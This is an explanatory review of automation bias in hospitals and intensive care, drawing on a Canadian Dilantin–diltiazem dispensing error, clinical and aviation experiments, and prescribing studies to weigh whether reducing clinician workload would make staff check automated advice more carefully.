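# Reducing automation bias in clinics and intensive care by cutting workload and giving noncritical tasks to other staff

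## What is automation bias, and how does it show up on a ward?

Automation bias is relying on automated advice instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself. Aviation researchers described it first, and it has since become a concern in medicine, where hospitals use software to analyse scans, check prescriptions and estimate which patients are getting worse. Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians alerts, predictions or recommendations about a patient, and it generally improves their decisions. Automation bias becomes a problem when the software gives wrong advice or misses something and the clinician fails to catch the error.

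A common proposal for reducing automation bias is to cut clinicians' workload, partly by giving their noncritical tasks to other staff, so that they have the time and attention to check automated advice. A noncritical task is one that can wait, or that someone with less training can do, without putting a patient at serious risk. Whether this can work depends on why people follow wrong advice. One example is a medication error in a Canadian hospital, which being busy only partly explains.

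### The Dilantin error

The case comes from *Understanding Human Over-reliance on Technology* (2016), a bulletin in which ISMP Canada, a medication-safety organisation, analysed an incident from a national reporting system. Its American sister organisation, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, retold the case in *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* (2016).

An elderly patient was admitted to hospital with new seizures. The admission orders included a handwritten order for the anticonvulsant phenytoin under its brand name, Dilantin, at 300 mg by mouth every evening. Before the pharmacy closed, a pharmacy worker entered the order into the computer so that nurses could get the drug overnight from the ward's automated dispensing cabinet. The worker was fairly new to the area, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *ISMP Canada* (2016), a commentary on the bulletin. The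 worker typed "dil", which brought up a list of both brand and generic names, but was interrupted before finishing. On returning, the worker selected diltiazem 300 mg. Diltiazem is a heart drug that lowers blood pressure and slows the pulse, and doctors do not use it for seizures.

On the ward, staff had correctly copied the Dilantin order by hand onto the medication administration record, the daily sheet of what a patient is due, and a nurse had checked it against the original order and cosigned it. The nurse who went to the cabinet saw that the record and the screen named different drugs, but believed the screen. The patient received one dose of long-acting diltiazem instead of Dilantin, an anticonvulsant. The error was discovered the next morning, when the patient had markedly low blood pressure and a slow heartbeat.

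The pharmacy worker made the wrong entry after being interrupted between typing three letters and choosing a line from a list. ISMP blames automation bias for both this worker's acceptance of diltiazem and the nurse's, but the first attribution is open to doubt. Patient Safety Solutions classes the wrong pick as a drop-down list error, which requires no particular trust in the computer. The nurse's decision at the cabinet is a much clearer case of over-reliance, because the nurse had the correct information in hand and noticed the conflict, but still followed the machine. A quieter pharmacy might well have prevented the wrong entry, but neither account mentions an interruption or a heavy shift on the ward, so nothing in them suggests that a quieter ward would have stopped the dose.

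### Bias, complacency and the two kinds of error

Automation complacency means monitoring an automated system too little to notice its failures. It overlaps with automation bias, and many writers treat the two as the same. The nurse at the cabinet compared the screen with the record and saw that they disagreed, so the nurse was not complacent in this sense. Taking out the drug without checking the record would have been complacent. This distinction matters for any plan to free up time, because extra minutes may make a comparison more likely but do not determine which source a person believes when the two disagree.

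Giving the diltiazem was a commission error, which means acting on automated advice that is wrong. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. A real case can have elements of both, as in a near-miss with insulin that Patient Safety Solutions describes. A physician who seldom ordered insulin misread "U-100", which is a concentration, as a dose of 100 units. The pharmacy system had no dose limits for insulin, so no warning appeared. The nurse was somewhat surprised by the dose, but scanned the patient's wristband and the drug, found that everything matched the electronic record, and gave the injection. Afterward, the nurse felt uneasy and checked the patient's earlier records, which showed a dose of 10 units. A blood test and intravenous glucose prevented serious harm.

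That nurse checked twice, but only the second check was verification, which means checking automated advice against an independent source such as the chart, the patient or a drug reference. The first check, a scan, compared the syringe with an electronic record that carried the same wrong order, so a match could not show whether the dose was right. In the Dilantin case, the nurse already had an independent source at hand, and could also have gone back to the prescriber's order or asked why a patient with seizures needed a heart drug.

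### Workload and cognitive load

Workload is the amount of work a person must do in a given time, including the number of tasks that compete for attention. Cognitive load is the mental effort the person is spending at a given moment. In the study of automation bias, cognitive load should not be treated as a direct measure of workload.

Suppose the nurse at the cabinet had eight patients, a ringing phone and a late drug round. The workload would be high, but a nurse who simply accepts what the screen shows puts very little effort into the decision, so the cognitive load at that moment is low. Tracking down the original order would raise it. Low cognitive load can therefore be a sign that someone has stopped checking. This complicates the proposal to relieve clinicians of work, because a lighter workload gives them room for more effort, but they may not use it to check.

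### Why people defer to the machine

ISMP gives three explanations, drawn from earlier reviews of the research. One is that people tend to choose the option that takes the least mental effort. Accepting what the screen showed took the nurse no effort, whereas resolving the conflict meant finding the order or perhaps trying to reach a pharmacist after hours. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment outside medicine that supports this explanation. In it, 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions, and they were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort.

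People also tend to believe that a machine's analysis is better than a person's. In the same experiment, participants with more favourable attitudes to AI corrected fewer of its mistakes. In a hospital, this belief can rest on a misunderstanding, because a display that looks fully automatic often depends on something a person typed, as when the cabinet's screen showed a colleague's mistake.

Still, trust in the machine cannot fully explain automation bias. In the October 2026 pilot study *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, participants, mostly nurses, reported less trust in the incorrect recommendations but still accepted half of them. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in diagnosis, describes an experiment that gave physicians the same wrong advice, attributed either to an AI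 or to a human expert. Their accuracy fell to a similar extent in both cases, so some of what is called automation bias may be a more general tendency to rely too much on advice.

The remaining explanation is shared responsibility, meaning that people put less effort into a task when a machine is doing it too. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes clinicians who accept a system's guidance and stop looking for confirming evidence, perhaps leaving the decision to it. The paper adds that the effect is reportedly strongest when the machine calls a case normal. Patient Safety Solutions suspects that something similar happens when two people double-check each other's work.

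These explanations have different implications for staffing. If nurses rely on automation to save effort, giving them more time should help, and ISMP expects the temptation to take the easiest option to grow with heavier workloads, multitasking and time pressure. But a nurse who trusts the cabinet over their own judgment, or who doesn't feel responsible for catching errors, has no more reason to check for them on a quiet night than on a busy one.

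### How often clinicians follow wrong advice

Two figures are often cited: clinicians abandon a correct answer for wrong advice in 6% to 11% of cases, and wrong advice raises the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. Both come from the systematic review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), *Automation bias*, which appeared in print in 2012. Goddard's doctoral thesis (2012), *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*, contains a longer version of the review, with details that make both figures look less reliable than their frequent citation suggests.

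The 6–11% range is the rate of negative consultations, in which a clinician answers correctly, consults the software and then switches to a wrong answer. Goddard regards this as the clearest measure of automation bias, because it leaves out people who were wrong before they saw any advice. Four studies reported rates of 6%, 7%, 8% and 11%, but none was designed to measure negative consultations or had a control group for them. The rates are also shares of all the cases in a study, including those in which the software was right, so the rate at which clinicians give way to wrong advice is unknown but must be higher. In the study with the 6% rate, clinicians also switched from a wrong diagnosis to a right one in 12% of cases after consulting the software. In the study with the 7% rate, the share of correct answers rose from 29% to 50% with the software's help.

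The 26% figure pools four small controlled experiments. Three tested how clinicians read electrocardiograms with computer interpretations, and the fourth tested whether nurses could spot errors in orders for children's drug infusions. Clinicians with faulty computer output made the wrong decision in 231 of 427 cases (54%), while those without it made the same kind of error in 172 of 407 (42%). The pooled risk ratio is 1.26 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.44), though two of the four studies had results that were individually consistent with no effect. The 26% is a relative increase on an already high error rate, and the absolute increase is about 12 percentage points. ISMP credits the figure to a 2014 paper, but the calculation already appears in the 2012 thesis.

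Mammography has for years been the standard example of automation bias with AI. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for classifying what a breast image shows. Each image came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The suggestions were right for all of the first ten images, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them, but wrong for 12 of the next 40.

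Accuracy fell sharply on those 12, and inexperienced readers were the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high. Average reading time also fell during the experiment, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). Readers may have grown complacent or become faster with practice.

The experiment shows that radiologists at every level of experience are susceptible, but its percentages do not apply directly to a clinic. Sánchez points out that the AI was simulated, its error rate of 12 in 40 was far above that of systems in clinical use, and no patient's care depended on the answers. The published summary also compares accuracy after right and wrong suggestions but gives no figure for unaided reading, so the drop in accuracy combines the benefit of right suggestions and the harm of wrong ones.

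A later study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, did include unaided reading. Nine readers assessed 20 cases with and without AI, and some of the AI's findings were false alarms. The table compares the two experiments. In the last two columns, a fall means that a false alarm led readers to suspect an aneurysm.

| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly, right suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly, wrong suggestion | False-alarm brain scans rated unremarkable, without AI | False-alarm brain scans rated unremarkable, with AI |
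|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Experience reduced automation bias for both kinds of scan. Among very experienced readers, the bias disappeared for the brain scans but only weakened for the mammograms, though each cell of the brain aneurysm results is based on just 30 ratings.

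In a pathology study, *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 image patches, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate in view. The AI improved performance overall, but in 38 of 560 cases, about 7%, an expert gave up a correct assessment for a wrong one under its influence. This is the most direct recent counterpart to the old 6–11% range, and by this measure the problem looks much the same as it did a decade and a half ago.

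*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested clinicians' treatment decisions for acute respiratory failure. Clinicians were less accurate when they saw inaccurate AI predictions than when they worked alone. They treated more patients who did not need treatment and failed to treat more patients who did.

Omission errors are studied less, but they may be the larger worry on a ward. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking experiment with ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service. Of the cancers the AI failed to mark, the readers caught a median of 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The sample was small and the test set deliberately included a high share of AI errors, but software used in hospitals can also miss many cases. A sepsis-prediction model used at hundreds of American hospitals missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes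 when researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, so a clinician reassured by the lack of an alert would often have been wrong.

Some evidence suggests that clinicians can also rely on AI too little. In *Calibrating Reliance*, a 2026 conference paper, Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini pooled simulations with over 300 medical professionals who had to record their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's. When the two disagreed, participants kept their own answer about 72% of the time, and they ignored good advice more often than they followed bad advice. A remedy that only makes clinicians more suspicious of software could therefore lose more correct diagnoses than it saves.

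### Why busy settings cause particular concern

According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch a system's errors when the system has usually been reliable, they are doing several tasks at once and their shift is nearly over. An intensive care nurse watching a ventilator, several infusion pumps and a row of alarms, or a clinic doctor with a few minutes per patient, may work in conditions close to these. *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis* adds complexity and fatigue to the list, and *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* gives the example of a junior doctor in a busy emergency department who consults an AI system about a patient with chest pain. In an editorial quoted in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, Rohan Khera of Yale University and colleagues expect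 clinicians' usual time pressures to compound the errors. Most of this is reasoning from general principles about attention, and the measured results are mixed. Goddard found several studies that linked higher workload to over-reliance, but also one in which harder trials improved performance, apparently because people inspected the data more closely. In the pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, a time limit did not make automation bias more frequent, but the resulting errors tended to be larger.

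## Do people monitor automation less well when they have more to do?

In laboratory experiments, people usually monitor automation less well when they have more to do, at least when the extra work must be done by hand. The best-known evidence comes from flight simulations in the 1990s, in which volunteers had to notice when an automated system had missed a fault. Those experiments are the closest laboratory match to taking tasks away from clinicians. They also showed a way to improve monitoring without reducing workload.

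### Three tasks at once

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft on a desktop computer in half-hour sessions. Participants did a tracking task by hand, managed the fuel supply and monitored a display of the aircraft's systems. Software detected and corrected malfunctions in those systems, and participants had to catch the ones it missed.

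The experimenters varied the software's reliability, meaning the percentage of malfunctions it caught. Reliability stayed high for some participants, stayed low for others, and switched between high and low every ten minutes for the rest. *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction* (Prinzel, 2002), a NASA report that reviews the experiment, gives the two levels as 87.5% and 56.25%, though other accounts give the lower one as 52%.

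When participants also had to do tracking and fuel management, those whose software had constant reliability caught only about 33% of the malfunctions it missed, while those whose software varied in reliability caught 82%. The difference emerged after about 20 minutes. When people only watched the system display, they caught nearly all the missed malfunctions, whether or not the software's reliability changed.

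Removing the other tasks had a large effect, but it left people with no competing work at all, which no ward can arrange. Parasuraman and colleagues did not test people with two tasks instead of three, so their results don't show how much monitoring improves when someone else takes over part of the load.

The participants with changing reliability matter just as much to the staffing proposal, because they had all three tasks and still caught 82%. If "nearly all" means close to 100%, varying the reliability recovered about three-quarters of the loss (49 of 67 percentage points) without removing any work. A full set of tasks made people neglect software whose reliability stayed constant, but they could still monitor well when it varied.

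Why variation helps is less clear. People may judge automation mainly by its most recent results. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (Strickland, Farrell and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed experiments in which students classified ships with automated advice. After each piece of advice, the students estimated how likely the next one was to be right. Their estimates lagged behind the true reliability and were strongly influenced by the most recent results. Someone who has just seen several misses might therefore stay alert for a while, and changing the reliability every ten minutes could renew the suspicion before it faded.

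This cannot be the whole explanation because, according to Prinzel, people monitored equally badly whether the constant reliability was high or low, even though the low-reliability software left almost half of the malfunctions uncorrected. Feedback may account for some of the difference. Students in the ship experiments learned after every decision whether the advice had been right, but people who missed a malfunction at the flight simulator may never have known.

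The basic result held up in a 1997 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, which Prinzel describes. People again monitored poorly when the automation's reliability was constant and well when it varied. The experimenters had moved the automated display to the centre of the screen, but people still missed failures, so the misses were not simply due to the display being at the edge of their view.

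### When failures are rare

Software that misses one malfunction in eight would be unusually unreliable for an aircraft. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) tested a more realistic case, in which the automation failed only once in a session. People were less likely to notice the failure if they also had manual flight tasks than if they only had to monitor the automation. They were also less likely to notice it if it happened late in the session rather than early.

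Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, used a similar single failure, but over three sessions. Participants flew by hand while monitoring several aircraft displays. Realistic levels of reliability severely impaired their monitoring, which got worse as they gained experience with the system. That decline is a concern for hospitals, where staff may use the same software for years.

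Monitoring was also worse when the displays took more mental effort to interpret. In a doctoral dissertation on the same questions, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity*, Bailey (2004) ranks this complexity among the most important influences on performance. Everyone in these studies had to fly and monitor at once, so the studies confirm that busy people miss rare failures but do not test whether less busy people would have caught them. The finding on complexity also suggests a limit of delegation, because taking over a nurse's other tasks does not make a confusing screen easier to check.

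### An experiment that found no complacency

Researchers at the US Federal Aviation Administration had looked for complacency a few years earlier and found almost none. Thackray and Touchstone (1989), in *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, had 40 students watch a simulated radar screen for two hours. The screen showed 16 aircraft at a time, and the harder part of the job was spotting two aircraft at the same altitude on the same flight path. Half the students had a computer aid that announced such pairs. The researchers warned these students that the aid would miss a few. It missed two, one early in the session and one near the end.

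In Thackray and Touchstone's study, students with the aid found 35 of the 40 conflicts that it missed (two for each of 20 students), and students without the aid found 36 of the same 40. Thackray and Touchstone had expected the students with the aid to depend on it and search less. Those students took an average of 28 seconds to find the first missed conflict, compared with 14 seconds for students without the aid, but the two groups were about equally fast by the end of the session.

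The aid missed too few pairs to keep the students on their guard. It caught 22 of the 24 that appeared during the session, or about 92%, slightly better than the high-reliability software of 1993. Prinzel reports that Parasuraman and colleagues attributed the lack of complacency to the short session and to the students only having to monitor. The session's length is a weak explanation, since it lasted two hours and complacency took only 20 minutes to appear in their own experiment.

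The lack of a competing task is a better one. The students also had to look for signs of a faulty altitude reading, but these appeared in the same blocks of text beside each aircraft, so a single scan of the screen covered both tasks. They didn't have to steer or manage anything by hand while they watched.

Thackray and Touchstone had a different explanation. They had told the students with the aid that backing up the computer was an important part of their job, and thought this might have kept the students motivated. Either or both explanations could be right. The experiment could also have missed a modest effect, because it had only two failures per student.

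### Where the attention goes

The usual explanation for all these results is that people divert attention from the automated task to keep up with the manual ones. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), an influential review, concludes that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with an automated task for a person's attention.

In the flight simulator, anyone who neglected the tracking task would soon see the error grow. Looking at the system display took attention away from tracking and usually revealed nothing to fix, because the software had usually dealt with any malfunction already. People therefore had good reason to look at the display less often. When they had no tracking to do, they could watch it without neglecting another task.

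Monitoring automation less when busy can be reasonable. A person who cannot watch everything should spend more time on what most needs it, and software that usually works needs less watching than a task no one else is doing. How much less depends on how much harm a missed failure could do. A student at a simulator can easily accept that risk, but an intensive care nurse who leaves an infusion pump unchecked for the same reason may endanger a patient. In that case, the fault may lie in giving one person more than anyone can watch, and telling the nurse to be more careful would not fix that.

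However, the people in the 1993 experiment watched software that missed almost half of the malfunctions no more closely than software that missed one in eight, so they were not simply making the best use of their attention. Routine may also have affected how closely they watched. Prinzel suggests that people form an early impression of the automation and stop reconsidering it. He draws on the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of premature cognitive commitment, that people who accept something without much thought tend to go on accepting it when they meet it again in the same form.

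The attentional account supports reducing workload, but it also suggests that some tasks interfere with monitoring much more than others. Tracking interferes a lot because performance suffers if it is neglected for even a few seconds. Restocking a cupboard can wait, so a nurse can stop to look at a monitor without much harm. Giving such noncritical tasks to other staff may therefore free many minutes of a shift without reducing workload at the moments when monitoring suffers most. The flight simulations did not test this, because all their competing tasks ran continuously.

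The 2010 review extends the same reasoning from complacency to automation bias, arguing that people who act on wrong advice give too little attention to the other evidence. This could apply even to the nurse in the Dilantin case, who noticed the conflict but may not have given it much thought. But this claim is harder to test than the one about monitoring, because it is much harder to observe how much thought someone gave to what information meant than whether they noticed a malfunction.

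In Prinzel's own experiment, greater self-efficacy, meaning people's confidence in their ability to monitor, reduced the potential for complacency but also limited how they used automation to manage their workload. If clinicians are similar, some of the most careful checkers may be among the least willing to give tasks to other staff.

### Can people have too little to do?

Underload means having so little to do that attention weakens. If it causes people to miss automation failures, then taking work from clinicians could lead them to miss more. This concern comes mainly from research on how much of a job automation should do. As automation does more of a job, people's workload falls and their routine performance improves, but they tend to lose track of the situation and cope less well when the automation fails. One proposed reason is that they have too little to do to stay engaged.

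In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) had 204 students run a simulated air traffic sector, accepting aircraft as they arrived, handing them off as they left and preventing conflicts between them. For half of the students, the automation highlighted aircraft that might come too close, and the students decided what to do. For the other half, the automation resolved the conflict itself by changing an aircraft's altitude. Both versions handled 24 of 30 conflicts correctly, and students had to catch the other six.

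The simulation paused every three minutes so students could rate their workload, fatigue, trust in the automation and engagement from 1 to 10. The researchers then examined whether the ratings before each failure predicted how well the student handled it.

Students did worse when they felt busier than usual. For each point a student's workload rating rose above their own average, the odds of resolving a missed conflict fell by a factor of 1.75. With a one-point rise, a student who would otherwise resolve 70% of them would resolve about 57%. The association appeared with both kinds of automation but was stronger when students had to resolve all the conflicts themselves. Fatigue had a similar but weaker association with missed conflicts.

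If underload were the main problem, students should have done better when they felt busier, and Griffiths and colleagues note that their result does not fit this. But the result is not strong evidence that reducing workload would help, because they measured how busy students felt and did not change how much they had to do. Students who were already losing track of the traffic might have rated their workload as high for that reason. An earlier experiment by the same group, with 102 students and the more automated version of the task, found no relationship between workload and performance after a failure.

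The analysis also tested only for a straight-line relationship, so it could not have shown that people do worst when they are either very busy or almost idle. The students had aircraft to accept and hand off throughout, so none came close to being idle. The result is therefore some reassurance about modest reductions in work, but little about a quiet night shift spent watching monitors.

One finding fits the older concern about automation that does too much. When the software resolved conflicts by itself, students took about 12 seconds longer to step in after it failed, although they resolved about as many of the conflicts it missed. But their reported workload was not clearly lower, and the small difference could have been due to chance. They may have been slower because the software had given them less reason to examine the aircraft involved. If so, it may be worth keeping tasks that make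 people look at the information they need, even when those tasks add to their workload.

Bailey and Scerbo had found that monitoring got worse as trust rose. Unexpectedly, the students in the 2025 study resolved more of the conflicts the automation missed when they trusted it more than usual. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that trust may have reflected a good sense of what the automation would catch or miss. Someone with that sense can rely on the software for most cases and watch for the kinds it tends to miss.

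Long periods of monitoring can make people bored and slower to notice things. In Thackray and Touchstone's experiment, boredom ratings doubled over two hours, from about 3 to 6 on a nine-point scale. Students without the aid took an average of 20 seconds to find a pair of aircraft in the first hour and 30 seconds in the second. Students with the aid were no more bored than the others. Thackray and Touchstone attributed the slowing to fatigue from scanning a crowded screen, which is a different problem from having too little to do.

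### Does time pressure make people rely on automation more?

Time pressure is a different form of workload from having many tasks, and the findings on it are less consistent. *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (2009) describes an experiment in which people used an automated aid to look for targets in a simulated drone mission. Those under time pressure depended on the aid more than those who had longer to consider its recommendations. Their greater dependence improved results when the aid was highly reliable and worsened them when it was not.

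*Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (2013) describes Rice and Keller's 2009 finding that time pressure can help people who are using a highly reliable aid. People with enough time tended to ignore the aid, and so did worse than it would have done alone. Under time pressure, they tended to follow it and matched or exceeded its performance.

An invented example shows why the aid's reliability matters. Suppose an aid is right 95% of the time and a person working alone is right 80% of the time. With plenty of time, the person follows the aid in a random half of cases and is correct 87.5% of the time overall. In a hurry, the person's own accuracy drops to 70%, but they follow the aid in a random 90% of cases, so overall accuracy rises to 92.5%. If the aid were right only 60% of the time, hurrying would reduce overall accuracy from 70% to 61%.

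Even with the good aid, though, the hurried person follows wrong advice more often, in 4.5% of all cases rather than 2.5%. Time pressure can therefore increase both overall accuracy and automation bias, so researchers may reach opposite conclusions depending on which they measure. Clinicians given extra time might use it to overrule software that was right, as participants in Cabitza and colleagues' simulations often did.

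Time pressure did not improve overall performance in two other experiments, in which people had either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect each X-ray image of luggage. When the aid gave its advice before people looked at the image, the shorter time reduced performance both with and without the aid. When the advice came after they had looked, the shorter time affected only those working without an aid. People with an aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone.

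Differences between the tasks may explain some of the disagreement. The 2013 paper found that time pressure helped less when targets were easy to find. People can then do nearly as well as a good aid, so they gain little by following it and still lose accuracy by hurrying. The timing of the advice also seems to matter, since an aid protected people from the effects of time pressure only if they had formed their own view first.

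People under time pressure may also use automation more often without changing how they think. Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues had participants match missiles to missions and tightened the time limits toward the end. Participants used the automation significantly more under pressure, but the researchers found no significant change in how they solved the problem. How often clinicians consult software during a busy shift is therefore weak evidence of whether they have stopped thinking for themselves.

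### From students at consoles to clinicians

Most participants in these experiments were students or other people without professional experience of the task. But the 2010 review found complacency in experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice does not remove it. So the general finding that manual work draws attention away from automation probably applies to clinicians too.

The flight and air traffic experiments probably apply most directly to intensive care. A nurse preparing a drug while a ventilator and several pumps run nearby has much the same problem as a person flying a simulator, and the likely mistake is an omission error. A doctor deciding whether to accept a recommended diagnosis is already looking at the software's advice, so the danger is instead a commission error. The experiments mainly measured whether people noticed that automation had missed something,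 so they provide little evidence about whether a less busy doctor would reject a wrong diagnosis.

The effects will probably differ in size between the laboratory and the clinic. Laboratory automation fails often so that researchers can collect enough data in an hour or two. Clinical software may fail much less often, in which case Bailey and Scerbo's results suggest that staff will monitor it even less well. It may also fail more often, like the sepsis model that missed two-thirds of cases. A hospital cannot copy the most effective change in the 1993 experiment, because it would have to let its software get worse every ten minutes. It could only try to give staff regular experience of failures more safely, such as through training.

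Checking also takes a clinician much more time and effort than it took the students. In the simulators, everything people needed was on the screens, and they could usually find a failure with a few seconds of attention. A nurse who doubts a dose may have to find the original order, examine the patient or wait for a pharmacist to call back. Extra time may therefore matter more on a ward than it did in the laboratory, but it would have to come in uninterrupted stretches long enough to finish a check.

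## Does workload cause automation bias in clinical decisions?

Experiments have not shown that a heavier workload makes clinicians follow wrong advice more often. In a prescribing experiment with medical students, harder cases and interruptions did not measurably change automation bias. In a pathology experiment, specialists abandoned the same number of correct answers for wrong advice with a time limit as without one. But neither experiment varied the total amount of work a clinician does over a shift, which is what delegation would mainly change.

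### Automation bias without multitasking

In the 1993 flight simulations, people missed far more failures when they had other tasks to do by hand. Most researchers who study how people work with machines came to believe that automation bias also occurs only when people multitask. In *Automation bias and verification complexity* (2017), Lyell and Coiera tested this belief against studies published between 1983 and 2015. They included only studies whose participants could have checked the automation and done the task without it. Of 890 papers, 40 qualified, and only six of those were about health care.

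Lyell and Coiera rated each task for verification complexity, which is roughly how hard it is to find out whether the automation is right. They found automation bias in people who had only one task to do, typically when the task was a diagnosis that was hard to verify. A nurse can check whether a pump is running by looking at it, but a doctor checking a computer's interpretation of an electrocardiogram has to read the electrocardiogram, which takes as much skill as interpreting it without the computer.

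The review concludes that automation bias seems to depend on the cognitive load of the decision, and suggests reducing that load. Because this load comes from the decision itself rather than from the clinician's other work, a clearer display might help more than delegating tasks.

The evidence behind the suggestion is also limited. Few of the 40 studies tested statistically whether people made more errors with automation than without it, and the studies reported the bias in very different ways. Diagnosis and monitoring differ in ways other than how hard they are to verify, so comparing studies cannot show that difficulty causes the bias. An experiment that varies the difficulty of a single task can test this more directly.

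### The prescribing experiment

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, ran such an experiment with 120 medical students in their last two years at Australian universities. Each student prescribed for nine invented patients on a simulated hospital system. Each scenario gave a short history and a list of drugs to order, and students had to order everything except the one drug that was unsafe for that patient. A pharmacist rated one of the nine errors as potentially lethal, five as serious and three as significant.

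In three of the scenarios, the software correctly warned about the unsafe drug. In three others, it missed the unsafe drug and warned about a safe one. A student could then make an omission error by ordering the unsafe drug or a commission error by leaving out the safe one. The remaining three had no alerts. The researchers told students when the alerts were off and advised them to use the drug reference built into the system.

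The researchers also varied the workload. Simple scenarios had six pieces of information, including three drugs. Complex ones had 17, including eight drugs, so there were many more possible conflicts to consider. In some simple scenarios, the system interrupted students while they were reading about a drug and gave them a dose calculation. They had to find and remember three pieces of information to do it, and had to answer before continuing.

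| Scenario | Omission errors, no alerts | Omission errors, correct alerts | Omission errors, incorrect alerts | Commission errors, no alerts | Commission errors, incorrect alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 45.8% | 7.5% | 79.2% | 3.3% | 69.2% |
| Simple, with interruption | 54.8% | 8.2% | 79.3% | 6.0% | 59.5% |
| Complex | 48.3% | 9.2% | 75.0% | 12.5% | 64.2% |

Correct alerts prevented most of the omission errors. Incorrect alerts did a lot of harm, even though the researchers had told students that the alerts were occasionally wrong and to always check them. In simple scenarios, students with incorrect alerts missed the unsafe drug 33 percentage points more often than students with no alerts.

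If a heavier workload increased automation bias, the gap between no alerts and incorrect alerts should have been wider in the complex and interrupted scenarios. It was slightly narrower, at about 27 points in the complex scenarios and 25 in the interrupted ones. With incorrect alerts, students made 4 points fewer omission errors in complex scenarios than in simple ones, but this could easily be due to chance. Interruptions changed the omission rate by 0.1 points. They seemed to reduce commission errors by about 10 points, but that could also have been chance.

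This does not prove that workload is irrelevant. Without alerts, students missed nearly half of the unsafe drugs in both simple and complex scenarios, so Lyell and colleagues suspect that the two types of scenario were too similar. Interrupted students had plenty of time to remember what they had been doing, and their half-finished orders were still on the screen. On a ward, a deteriorating patient might interrupt a clinician for twenty minutes. People can also still make errors when they return to an unfinished entry, as the pharmacy worker in the Dilantin case did.

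The experiment also had little chance of detecting a workload effect of 5 or 10 percentage points, which would matter to a hospital. The researchers chose the number of students to detect a difference of 25 points between incorrect alerts and no alerts. Incorrect alerts already led more than three-quarters of students to miss the unsafe drug, which left limited room for workload to make things worse.

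Another experiment partly addresses the objection about complexity. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt asked general practitioners what they would prescribe in cases that a panel of practitioners had sorted by difficulty. According to Lyell and colleagues, the doctors' unaided accuracy differed significantly between medium and difficult cases. The cases therefore did differ in difficulty, but this had no effect on commission errors.

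### Why the students who erred had lower cognitive load

The same group analysed the students' cognitive load in *The effect of cognitive load and task complexity on automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2018) to see whether high load caused automation bias. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019) summarise the result in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*. Students who made omission errors had significantly lower cognitive load than those who did not, while there was no difference for commission errors.

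Low cognitive load can be a sign that someone didn't check, as with the nurse at the dispensing cabinet, so it would be a mistake to conclude that a lighter workload causes errors. A student who sees no alert and orders all eight drugs has the same workload as one who looks each of them up, but puts in less effort. The researchers did nothing to cause the lower load. Knowledge may also matter, since a student who doesn't know that two drugs interact has less to think about.

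The researchers did control the complexity of the scenarios. Students found the complex ones significantly more demanding but did not make more automation bias errors in them. That students noticed the difference weakens the suspicion that the two levels of complexity were too similar.

Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera suggest another explanation, that even the simple scenarios were complex enough to produce automation bias. This is possible. If so, delegation could hardly simplify a ward nurse's work enough to prevent it, because the simple scenarios involved only three drugs, one patient and no deadline.

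Low cognitive load is not a reliable sign of error either. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes an experiment in which Ong and colleagues gave clinicians difficult eye cases to work through with and without a conversational AI. With the AI, clinicians became more confident and felt less mental burden whatever the outcome, even when they changed a right answer to a wrong one. The rise in confidence was unjustified in about a third of cases. A hospital would therefore learn little about whether staff were catching errors by asking them if new software or a new staffing plan made the work feel easier.

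### Checking when there is no hurry

In the 2019 analysis, Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera examined what the students did to verify the software. For every scenario without interruptions, they used the system's logs of which drug reference pages each student opened and for how long.

With no alerts, students spent an average of 34% of their time in the drug reference. This fell to 26.6% with incorrect alerts and 18.2% with correct ones. Each student worked under all three conditions, and the researchers randomised which patient was paired with each condition, so the alerts probably caused the drop. These averages exclude the scenarios in which students never opened the reference, which made up more than a third of the total. Eleven of the 120 students never opened it at all.

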